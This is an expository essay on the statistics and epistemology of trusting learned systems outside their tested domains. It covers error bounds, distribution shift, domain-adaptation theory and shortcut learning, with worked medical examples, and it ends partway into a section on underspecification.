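# Why a learned system's past accuracy may not license trust in new domains

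## The argument from past accuracy to future trust

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to data, not from rules written by hand. Spam filters, programs that look for fractures in X-rays and the large language models behind chatbots are all learned systems. A large one has billions of parameters, and reading them rarely explains why it gave a particular answer, so people mostly judge these systems by their results. A system's track record is the set of its past outputs that somebody checked, with the verdict on each. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers of science have studied what a track record entitles a user to believe about unchecked answers.

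Suppose a hospital pharmacist puts 300 questions about adult doses of common drugs to a language model. She looks up every answer in the hospital's formulary, and all 300 are right. Then a doctor on the neonatal ward needs a dose for a baby born ten weeks early, and the pharmacist asks the model. The answer arrives in the same assured prose as the other 300. It is natural to think that a model with that record is probably right again. Spelled out, the reasoning needs four premises:

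1. The record premise: the verdicts in the track record are correct.
2. The sample premise: the checked outputs fairly represent all the outputs the system produced.
3. The likeness premise: the new task is like the checked tasks in whatever affects accuracy.
4. The identity premise: the system giving the new answer is the one that earned the record.

From these it follows that the new answer is about as likely to be right as the checked answers were.

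Any of the four premises can fail while the others hold. The record premise fails if the formulary is out of date. The sample premise is in doubt if the pharmacist checked only the answers that were quick to look up, and the identity premise is in doubt if the supplier switched to a new model under the old name. In her case, the obvious problem is the likeness premise. A premature baby's kidneys and liver clear drugs differently from an adult's, so scaling an adult dose down by weight can give a badly wrong dose. The model may account for this correctly, but none of the 300 questions tested whether it does.

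### How developers test a learned system

Developers follow the pharmacist's procedure on a larger scale. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede 2022) describes how a training algorithm runs through a set of examples, the training data, and keeps adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. Developers then measure accuracy on test data, which they kept out of training. Deployment data are the cases users bring afterwards. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers, on which developers run many systems to compare them.

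The distribution of a setting is how often each kind of case occurs in it. Test cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they all come from the same distribution and no case affects which one comes next. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) explain how this assumption helps developers estimate a model's true risk, which is its average loss in practice. Developers can only measure the model's empirical risk, its average loss on data they already have. The empirical risk is a reliable estimate of the true risk under certain conditions, including that the test set is large enough and that the distribution in practice is identical to that of the known data. Huang and Grote add that models often do exceedingly well in training and then fail in the real world.

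The condition that the distributions be identical is a strict form of the likeness premise. A test score cannot confirm that this condition holds, because developers compute the score only from known data.

### What 300 correct answers establish

If the 300 questions are independent and the model has the same error rate p on each, the probability of no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A model that errs on average once in 200 questions (p = 0.5%) would therefore answer all 300 correctly about 22% of the time. The probability falls to 4.9% for p = 1% and 0.2% for p = 2%. Statisticians conventionally rule out values of p that would give an error-free run less than a 5% chance. For n questions, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that after n cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the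 error rate is about 3/n, or 1% for the pharmacist.

Drug-safety specialists rely on the same rule when a trial finds no instance of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The formula includes the sample size but leaves out the thoroughness of detection, which matters just as much, so it takes the record premise for granted. If the pharmacist's checking catches only half of the model's errors, a clean run of 300 puts an upper bound of 1% on the rate of errors she would catch, and 2% on the rate of all errors.

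Laplace's rule of succession instead gives the probability that the next answer is right. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* explains the rule with an urn that holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Before the first draw, every proportion is assumed to be equally likely, and each ball goes back into the urn after it is drawn. After s white balls in n draws, the probability that the next ball is white is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the pharmacist counts each right answer as a white ball, the probability that the next answer is right is 301/302, or about 99.7%.

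If we start with a flat distribution over the model's accuracy θ, each right answer multiplies that distribution by θ. After 300 right answers and no wrong ones, the distribution is proportional to θ³⁰⁰ and its mean is 301/302. But the chance that the next 300 answers will all be right is only 301/601, just over one half, even if the new questions come from the same domain as the old ones.

Both results depend on treating the cases as exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of the same outcomes is equally probable. With the urn, white then black is as likely as black then white. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable series behaves like a series of independent draws at some fixed but unknown rate, which is the situation Laplace's rule describes.

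The pharmacist can test whether she accepts this assumption by imagining that exactly one of the model's 301 answers is wrong. If the cases are exchangeable, she should think the mistake is equally likely to be in any of them. She probably would if the last question were about another adult dose. But because it is about a premature baby, she would check that answer first.

The same conclusion follows algebraically. If the model's error rate is p on adult questions and q on neonatal questions, the probability of the observed record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which does not depend on q. The record therefore gives her no reason to change her opinion of q unless she already believed that p and q were related. That belief may be quite reasonable, since a model that gets 300 adult doses right has evidently picked up some pharmacology, and some of it should apply to babies. But any change in her opinion of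 q then depends on the assumed link, which adult answers alone cannot test. Statisticians have weaker assumptions for such cases, including "partial exchangeability", under which order is irrelevant within each kind of case but the kinds may differ. As Henderson notes of weakened assumptions in general, however, they no longer fix one probability for the next case, only a class of possible ones.

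In drug safety, the usual remedy is to count each subgroup separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule of three to subgroups by age and gender, each with its own sample size. If 60 of the pharmacist's 300 questions concerned patients over eighty, the bound for those patients is 3/60, or 5%, five times the 1% bound for all 300 questions. None of the questions concerned premature babies, so no error rate can be ruled out for them, not even 100%. Laplace's formula gives 1/2 for this group, which only reflects its starting assumption that all error rates are equally likely.

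### Hume's problem and the narrower doubt

A philosopher might object that none of this is new, since no amount of past experience proves anything about the future. David Hume made that argument in 1739. He held that when we infer from observed to unobserved cases, we presuppose that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. We cannot establish this resemblance by pure reasoning, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, or by experience, because anyone who argues from experience already assumes it. Henderson surveys the many attempts to answer Hume, none of which has won general agreement.

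Hume's doubt about induction applies to bread, sunrises and bridges as much as to language models, so it gives nobody a reason to trust language models less than other things. The doubt that matters for the pharmacist is much narrower. She can accept that induction works within a population, so if 300 fairly chosen adult-dose answers were right, she may expect the next adult-dose answer to be right. She can still doubt whether the neonatal question belongs to that population.

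Even strong defences of induction leave room for doubt about trusting a system in a new domain. Donald Williams and David Stove tried to justify induction by logic alone. They argued that most large samples match their populations, so a given large sample probably does too, and that if nearly all members of a population have some property, a given member probably has it. Critics replied that the argument works only for random samples. Defenders answered that one need not know the sample is random, but according to Henderson they conceded that someone with reason to think the sampling procedure favours certain individuals should not draw the inference. A pharmacist who chose to test a system only on adult doses has such a reason.

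### Duede's argument against brute induction

The problems so far have concerned new kinds of cases. Duede makes a stronger claim about deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. He argues that "brute inductive" justification, which relies only on a system's past success, is never enough to support the belief that a deep learning model is reliable.

He sets aside the track record of deep learning as a whole, because nobody has counted the failed attempts to train a good model, and those failures should not count against a particular model that works. That leaves the model's own performance on test data. He grants that a model that does well on a large i.i.d. test set has an excellent track record, but there are three reasons not to rely on that record alone.

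Researchers do not yet know under what conditions deep learning models generalise well or badly. One reason is underspecification, which means that training can yield many models that score equally well on tests but behave differently in use. Another is that data in many fields have fat tails, so extreme cases are far more common than in a bell curve, and a test set can include many of them and still miss most. A third is that the models are opaque. Researchers can read every weight in a network but generally cannot say what higher-level rule the weights implement, so they cannot inspect the rule to see where it will fail.

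The fat-tail point does little to weaken a bound based on a simple count of right and wrong answers. If future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, the 1% bound holds however strange the tail is, because strange cases appear in the sample in proportion to their frequency. The point matters more when some errors are more harmful than others. Suppose a system fails once in a thousand cases, and each failure does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. It has a 74% chance of getting through 300 test cases without a failure. The measured loss would then be zero, while the true average loss would be equivalent to ten ordinary errors per case.

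The case against extending trust to new domains is strongest when a model is opaque and its user doesn't know its limits. Huang and Grote observe that, on the standard approach, opacity is irrelevant to reliability because developers establish reliability by induction alone. That is fair as long as cases stay within the tested population. When a case may fall outside it, the user has to know where the model's competence ends, and she can't work that out from the design of an opaque model.

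Duede compares deep learning models with early telescopes, which were also opaque to their users because seventeenth-century astronomers did not understand how lenses magnified. He argues that astronomers were still entitled to rely on telescopes once they had found the limits by experiment, because a stable physical process connected the image to the sky. Computer simulations offer a different assurance, because their builders know the equations and the conditions under which the numerical methods apply. A deep learning model has no such direct causal link to the thing it describes and contains no known theory. Duede finds that the grounds for relying on human experts do not apply to these models either.

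He argues that a good test score is not enough by itself to justify trust in a deep learning model, but he does not conclude that deep learning is unreliable or that scientists are wrong to use it. He calls the view that nothing can justify trust in such models "overly pessimistic" and expects the justification to come from experiments on the models themselves, including the still immature techniques for explaining their behaviour.

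### The reliabilist reply

Some philosophers would say this asks too much of the user. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one whose results are mostly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that this is why eyesight and memory justify beliefs while wishful thinking does not. On this view, people were right to trust their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. Reliabilists would therefore reply to Duede that a learned system that is in fact reliable justifies belief in its outputs even if nobody understands it.

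*Grounds for trust* (2019) applied the idea to computer simulations under the name "computational reliabilism", and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended it to machine learning. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the modest claim that reliability gives a person defeasible reasons (ones that further evidence can overturn) to let an output inform action and further deliberation.

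The reply succeeds against the view that opacity alone rules out justified belief, but it helps much less with a new kind of task. Goldman's process has to be reliable in the relevant circumstances, and *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) equates the chance of forming a true belief with the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". The pharmacist needs to know which situations are relevant. "Answering dosing questions" may be a reliable process while "answering neonatal dosing questions" is not, and philosophers call the problem of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem.

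A person can also use a reliable process without being able to tell that it is reliable. In 1980, Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his gift. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was plainly unjustified, although the process that produced it was reliable. If the model happens to be excellent on neonatal doses, the pharmacist is in Norman's position, with no evidence that it is.

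One reliabilist answer is that people build a mental list of approved processes from observed track records, and count a belief as justified if its source is on the list or strongly resembles something on it. This describes quite well how people judge. But it relies on track records again, and also on the likeness premise, since somebody has to decide what counts as a strong resemblance.

Durán avoids some of this by defining reliability as a tendency to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up, rather than as track record alone. Test accuracy is then one indicator of reliability, alongside validation against independent data, the expert knowledge that went into the design, and scrutiny by other researchers. His cautionary example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort some 1,850 ID photographs into criminals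 and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original score was not due to overfitting. Durán still sees no justification for judging from a face that someone is a criminal. The high score measures agreement with labels that recorded who had a conviction or was wanted by the police, and what counts as criminal depends on laws and social circumstances that a photograph does not show.

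He also accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. By his account, IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, although he notes reports that many claims made for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched, or came close to, the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Hospitals there therefore could not rely on the American record to judge how the program would do on their own patients, though disagreement with local doctors does not prove that the program was wrong.

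## Distribution shift and what accuracy on one population says about another

A South Korean hospital that adopts an American cancer program may see patients of different ages with a different mix of cancers, and its doctors may follow different treatment guidelines. Each of these is a distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of cases on which developers trained or tested a system and the one on which people use it. The hospital can work out the program's local accuracy from the old test results after some kinds of shift but not others, and it often can't tell from the new cases alone which kind has happened.

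### Covariate, label and concept shift

Here x is the input, such as a patient's symptoms, and y is the right answer, such as the diagnosis. A shift occurs whenever P(x, y), the probability of meeting input x together with answer y, differs between testing and use. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2011), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues found that researchers used six names for this idea, and that one paper defined covariate shift in two incompatible ways. They proposed standard definitions for three types of shift.

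In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes, but P(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a hospital whose patients change because wealthier people move into the area. A pharmacist there would get a different mix of dosing questions, although the right dose for any given patient would stay the same.

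Label shift (Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it prior probability shift) is a change in P(y), the frequency of each answer, while P(x|y) stays the same. In a flu epidemic, more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms. This can make an earlier accuracy figure wrong even if the model does as well as before on every disease. As *Machine Learning and Knowledge* points out, if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely reports it will nearly always be right. A model that never reports it would be 98% accurate on those patients, but only 60% accurate in a specialist clinic where 40% of patients have the disease.

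Concept shift is a change in the link between inputs and correct answers. Suppose new safety evidence leads the editors of the pharmacist's formulary to halve the maximum dose of a drug. If she asks the model exactly what she asked last year, the answer that was right then is now wrong. The link can also change when the same condition starts to produce different inputs. In Hatherley's example, a hospital replaces its records software. The patients and their diseases are the same, but the new software may format the information differently, and a diagnostic model may misread it.

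Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered concept shift the hardest of the three types. They thought the problem was, for the time being, "impossible to solve" when the mix of cases and the link between inputs and labels change together.

### Reweighting a test score

Covariate shift is the easiest type to calculate with. Suppose a program that reads X-rays is right on 99% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones (all numbers here are invented). Its developers test it on a set of 90% routine cases. A specialist hospital then buys it, but only 30% of that hospital's cases are routine.

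- Test accuracy: 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%
- Accuracy at the hospital: 0.3 × 99% + 0.7 × 60% = 71.7%

The program's accuracy on each kind of case is unchanged, but its overall accuracy has dropped by more than 23 percentage points. The hospital could have predicted this only if the developers had published the two separate figures. The overall figure of 95.1% could have come from many other pairs of figures, including 95.1% on both kinds of case, which would have meant no drop.

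Statisticians call this calculation importance weighting. It weights each test case by its kind's share in the new setting divided by that kind's share in the test. A routine case counts for 0.3/0.9, or one third, and an unusual case for 0.7/0.1, or seven, so the result depends heavily on the few unusual cases in the test. If the developers used 300 cases, only 30 were unusual, and 18 right answers out of 30 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 77%. The hospital's expected accuracy could be anywhere from 58% to 84%, even if we treat the 99% for routine cases as exact.

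The method also assumes that accuracy within each kind of case stays the same. A "routine" X-ray from an old scanner may be harder to read than one from a new scanner. The hospital can guard against this by dividing the cases more finely, but then it has fewer test cases of each kind.

A larger test would narrow the interval, but it would not help with a kind of case that the test leaves out. Suppose the hospital's X-rays are 30% routine, 50% unusual and 20% from infants, and that the test included no infants. The weight for an infant's X-ray would be 0.2/0, which is undefined. As *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes, importance weighting does not apply when the source data fail to cover the new domain. If a is the program's accuracy on infants, its accuracy at the hospital is

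0.3 × 99% + 0.5 × 60% + 0.2 × a = 59.7% + 0.2a.

As with the pharmacist's neonatal questions, the record puts no limit on a, the accuracy on infants. Overall accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 59.7% (if a is 0%) to 79.7% (if a is 100%). The range is 20 points wide because infants make up 20% of the population.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Cases don't usually arrive sorted into kinds. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a more general result for systems that give yes-or-no answers. They call the population with known answers the source (S) and the new population the target (T). Let H be the class of rules that the training algorithm could have chosen. Then for every rule h in H,

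ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_T(h) is the rule's error rate on the target and ε_S(h) its error rate on the source, which an ordinary test estimates.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the two populations look to rules of this class. Take two rules in H and find how often they disagree with each other on the source and how often on the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of rules. Nobody needs the right answers to calculate it, because two rules can disagree whichever of them is right. Researchers can estimate it by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If the best such classifier has an error rate of e on equal numbers of each, half the divergence is about 1 − 2e. A classifier that can do no better than a coin toss gives zero. One that is right 60% of the time gives 0.2, which already allows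 the target error to be 20 points higher than the source error. (With finite samples the bound includes a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error of any single rule in H, where a rule's combined error is its error rate on the source population plus its error rate on the target population.

The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h\*. Whenever h is wrong about a target case, either h\* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which they disagree on the target. By the definition of the divergence, that rate can exceed their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities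 gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h\*'s source and target errors.

Measuring λ requires the right answers in the new domain. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter trained on some people's mail and then given to a new user. Suppose the old and new users receive identical mail, and 30% of it consists of newsletters that the old users want and the new user considers spam. The divergence is zero, but λ is at least 0.3 because any rule misclassifies each newsletter for either the old users or the new one. A perfect filter for the old users will misjudge 30% of the new user's mail. Because the inboxes are identical, detecting these errors requires the new user's own labels.

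Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the case that matters most in practice. This is reasonable for spam, since people mostly agree about what spam is. It may be reasonable for drug doses too, but the bound is still of little use to the pharmacist. A simple classifier can tell a question about a premature baby from one about an adult, so for any reasonably rich class of rules the divergence is close to its maximum and the bound allows any error rate, including zero. The bound therefore doesn't show that the model is bad at neonatal doses.

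### Why unlabelled cases are not enough

A hospital usually has plenty of new cases before anyone has checked the program's answers to them, but these unlabelled cases alone can't establish how accurate the program is. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even someone who knew the source distribution and the target's mix of inputs exactly could not work out a classifier's target accuracy without assumptions about the shift. Those assumptions must determine P(y|x) in the target uniquely, which makes finding the accuracy as hard as finding the best possible predictor.

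In an invented example, a clinic's program has learned to report flu whenever a patient has a cough. In an ordinary month, 20 of every 100 patients have flu, and 18 of them cough. Of the other 80, 16 cough. The program is therefore right about 18 patients with flu and 64 without, an accuracy of 82%. The next month, 55 of every 100 patients cough, and nobody has yet tested any of them for flu.

| What happened | What stayed the same | Accuracy now |
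|---|---|---|
| A flu epidemic (label shift) | How often people with flu cough, and how often people without it do | 85% |
| A nearby chest clinic closed and sent over its coughing patients (covariate shift) | The chance that a patient with a cough has flu, and that one without a cough does | 73% |
| Wildfire smoke made people without flu cough (concept shift) | The share of patients with flu, and how often they cough | 61% |

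All three events produce exactly 55 coughing patients in 100. A method that uses only coughs must give the same estimate each time, so it is wrong in at least two of the three cases. Garg and colleagues give a version with bell curves in which any method that correctly estimates error under covariate shift is wrong under label shift, and vice versa. They conclude that no method works for every kind of shift. They also offer a practical method that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence on the new cases. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but they acknowledge that, by their theorem, it must fail on some shifts.

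Analysts therefore have to choose an assumption, and Tasche (2023) describes reasoning about causes as a popular way to do so. Flu causes coughs, so an analyst at the clinic might well assume label shift and report 85%, which would be 24 points too high in the smoky month. A modest number of flu tests would reveal the mistake, because half the patients have flu in the epidemic and only a fifth do in the smoky month.

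### Accuracy on the line

These theorems cover every possible shift, including very contrived ones, and real shifts may be less damaging. The best evidence that they are comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), for which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models. For each pair of populations, they trained many models on one and plotted each model's accuracy on fresh cases from that population against its accuracy on fresh cases from the other. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the answer of the most similar training example, to the leading image networks of the time.

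On most pairs, the points fell very close to a straight line. The table gives some of the results. R² is the share of the variation in post-shift accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Training population | New population | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the same test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of its test | 219 | 0.996 |
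| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | Photographs from cameras at other sites | 66 with earlier training on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| The same wildlife photographs | The same other sites | 63 without it | 0.536 |

Training a model for longer, or on more data from the original population, moved it along the line but not off it. Old and simple methods mostly lay on the same line as neural networks. The Ben-David bound does not predict this regularity. Miller and colleagues observe that such bounds make the new accuracy predictable only when it must be nearly equal to the old one, but in their experiments it was predictable even though it differed substantially.

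This is good evidence that the more accurate of two models will remain more accurate on a new population. A buyer who has to choose between two models and can't test either on the new population has reason to pick the one that scored higher on the old population.

A model can keep its rank after a shift and still become too inaccurate to use. Miller and colleagues drew their lines on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy into a position on a bell curve and stretches out the differences near 100%. In a simplified mathematical model of their results, the shift multiplies that position by a constant. With a constant of 0.7, which they used in a simulation, an accuracy of 99% falls to about 95%, 95% to about 87.5%, and 90% to about 81.5%. The ranking stays the same and the line fits almost perfectly, but the best model now makes about five times as many errors. A hospital that can tolerate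 an error rate of no more than 2% could not use it, even though it is still the most accurate model available.

A user also can't tell from the old scores how steep the line is. Someone first has to test several models on labelled cases from the new population. A hospital that had tested ten models on neonatal doses might be able to predict how an eleventh would do, but the pharmacist has tested only one model, and only on adults.

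### Where better models do worse

Even the claim about ranking has exceptions, some of which Miller and colleagues reported. One set of models was trained to detect tumours in slides of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. Models that all scored 95% on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. The spread persisted when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, so luck in individual runs does not fully explain it. A buyer comparing only the original test scores could not have told which models would fail at the new hospital.

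Sometimes the correlation between accuracy before and after a shift is negative, so models that score better before the shift tend to score worse after it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found data sets in which models with higher accuracy on the original data tended to do better on new cases overall but worse on some groups of them. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not everywhere. To find these groups, the researchers trained up to 4,200 models per data set, recorded which new cases each one got right, and searched for sets of cases that showed the reversed pattern.

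In the most striking result, the researchers trained models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether a patient had any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the first four collections and their accuracy on the fifth was 0.86 over all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 on a selected group of 55,000 (77%). Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest region around the heart.

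It may seem impossible for the trend to be negative on three quarters of the cases and strongly positive on the whole. Suppose model A is right on 78% of the large group and 96% of the rest, while model B is right on 80% and 76%. If the large group makes up three quarters of the cases, A scores 82.5% overall and B scores 79%. A is the better model on average and the worse one for most patients. (These figures are invented too.)

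The researchers searched for groups with a negative correlation, so they might have found such groups in any data. Several checks count against this. The negative correlation held in each group for models that weren't used in the search, even models from different families of network. Groups chosen at random kept a strong positive correlation, and groups of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the search was not just collecting hard cases. But the groups varied a lot in size. In PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest clearly negative group was only 6% of the new images.

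The result is also about ranking, so a negative correlation doesn't mean that the better models did badly in absolute terms. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested general image-text models without training them on these tasks, the correlations on the selected groups stayed positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against taking this as proof of robustness, because the models may have already seen the public test images, or the old and new images may have been equally unfamiliar to them. It is therefore uncertain how far the finding applies to today's general-purpose models.

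In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and other colleagues offer a further explanation for the upward lines. They argue that many popular test sets leave out harmful shifts in spurious correlations. If so, the straight lines partly reflect which shifts researchers happened to collect, and they offer little reassurance to a user whose own shift is harmful.

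An average can hide low accuracy on one group as well as a reversed ranking. Waterbirds is a standard set of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a model trained in the ordinary way was right on 81.08% of the test pictures but on only 34.41% of one group. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports 57.3% accuracy on the worst group under ordinary training and 80.8% after a correction. Because overall accuracy weights each group by its share of the pictures, a model used in a park whose pictures came mostly from the worst group would have an accuracy close to that group's figure, whatever its average on the test set.

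Researchers who know about such groups can test them separately, but they need enough cases, because a poor model can get two right by chance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways of correcting models that rely on spurious correlations. In all but one of its data sets, the researchers had just two validation examples from each minority group, and they used results on those examples to help choose between versions of a model. The chosen models did markedly worse on the final test than in validation, and on the harder data sets the wrong version sometimes scored higher in validation.

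## Shortcut learning and right answers for the wrong reasons

In the Waterbirds training pictures, water behind a bird usually means a waterbird, so a network can reduce its loss by recognising water instead of birds. A rule like this, called a shortcut, gives right answers on the training and test data but fails where an accidental regularity in those data is absent. Shortcuts are a problem for the likeness premise because a user who doesn't know about the regularity can't check whether the new task shares it.

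*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many examples of shortcut learning. Image networks that recognise cows on grass can fail to recognise them on a beach, and a network may label a green hillside with no animals a "herd of grazing sheep".

Shortcuts arise because a model can reduce its loss by using any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to what the label names. Developers usually test the model on a random part of the same dataset, where an accidental correlation between feature and label is about as strong as in the training part. A rule that exploits the correlation therefore does as well on the test as it did in training.

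### Two rules with the same test score

Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants a program to tell two white tablets apart in photographs, one grooved and one smooth. The technicians who took the training photographs happened to put every grooved tablet on a blue tray and every smooth one on a grey tray. The program could learn to distinguish the tablets by the groove or by the colour of the tray.

| Photographs (half of each tablet) | Groove rule | Tray rule |
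|---|---|---|
| Test set, with the same trays as in training | 100% | 100% |
| Both tablets on grey trays | 100% | 50% |
| Trays swapped | 100% | 0% |

A larger test set of the same kind would not help. Both rules would score perfectly on any number of photographs with the original trays, so by Bayes' theorem a perfect score does not change the odds between them. If the pharmacist thought the two rules equally likely before the test, she should still think so after 300 or 300,000 right answers.

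The shortcut can even get the better test score. Suppose glare sometimes hides the groove, so the groove rule is right on only 95% of the photographs, while the technicians used their usual trays 98% of the time. A developer who chooses by test score will then choose the tray rule. If the technicians later reverse their habit, the tray rule will be right only 2% of the time, while the groove rule will still be right 95% of the time.

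Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four groups, each contained in the one before:

1. All possible rules, including those that fail even on the training data.
2. Rules that work on the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning that they fail on fresh data from the same source.
3. Rules that also work on an i.i.d. test. This group includes the shortcuts.
4. The intended solution, which also works on data that differ systematically from the training data.

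Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut, so the shortcuts a network can take depend on its design as well as its data. But nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the feature people care about, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution depends on what people want from the system.

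The pharmacist's 300 questions have the same weakness. A model that always gave the dose most often printed next to a drug's name might well answer every question about adult doses of common drugs correctly, and so would a model that took account of the patient's age, weight and kidney function. The two would give different answers for the premature baby, for whom the first might give the adult dose.

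### Pneumonia detection across hospitals

The best-known demonstration in medicine is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

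A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The likely reason is that an X-ray's source was a strong clue to the diagnosis, since 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia but 1.2% of the NIH ones did. A model that ranked X-rays only by source, without using the images, scored 0.861, because more than 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH.

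Zech and colleagues confirmed that a network could recognise an X-ray's source by training one that correctly identified more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used, among other things, a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also revealed the source. When they divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, about 36 regions per X-ray were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

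The pneumonia network's score of 0.931 overstated how well it could find pneumonia, even at the hospitals that supplied its training data. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone, because an X-ray's source can't help the network rank patients who all come from that source. The Indiana score is in line with these, so the drop from 0.931 doesn't show that the network lost skill there.

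To test the explanation, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each source varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
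| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Of the five networks, the one with the worst internal score had the best score in Indiana. Someone who picked a network by internal score, the usual test, would have picked the one that did worst there.

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The labels also differed, since Mount Sinai's counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Networks trained on a single source did about as well on the Indiana X-rays as on those from their own source, but worse on those from the other source. The controlled comparison is stronger evidence than any one of these scores, because the five training sets came from the same two sources and differed by design only in how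 the pneumonia cases were split between them.

### Training runs that tie on the test

Zech and colleagues knew which regularity to look for, but usually nobody does. Even when nobody has found a shortcut, a track record can be weak evidence simply because of underspecification, one of Duede's reasons for not relying on test scores alone. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much models with the same test score can differ elsewhere.

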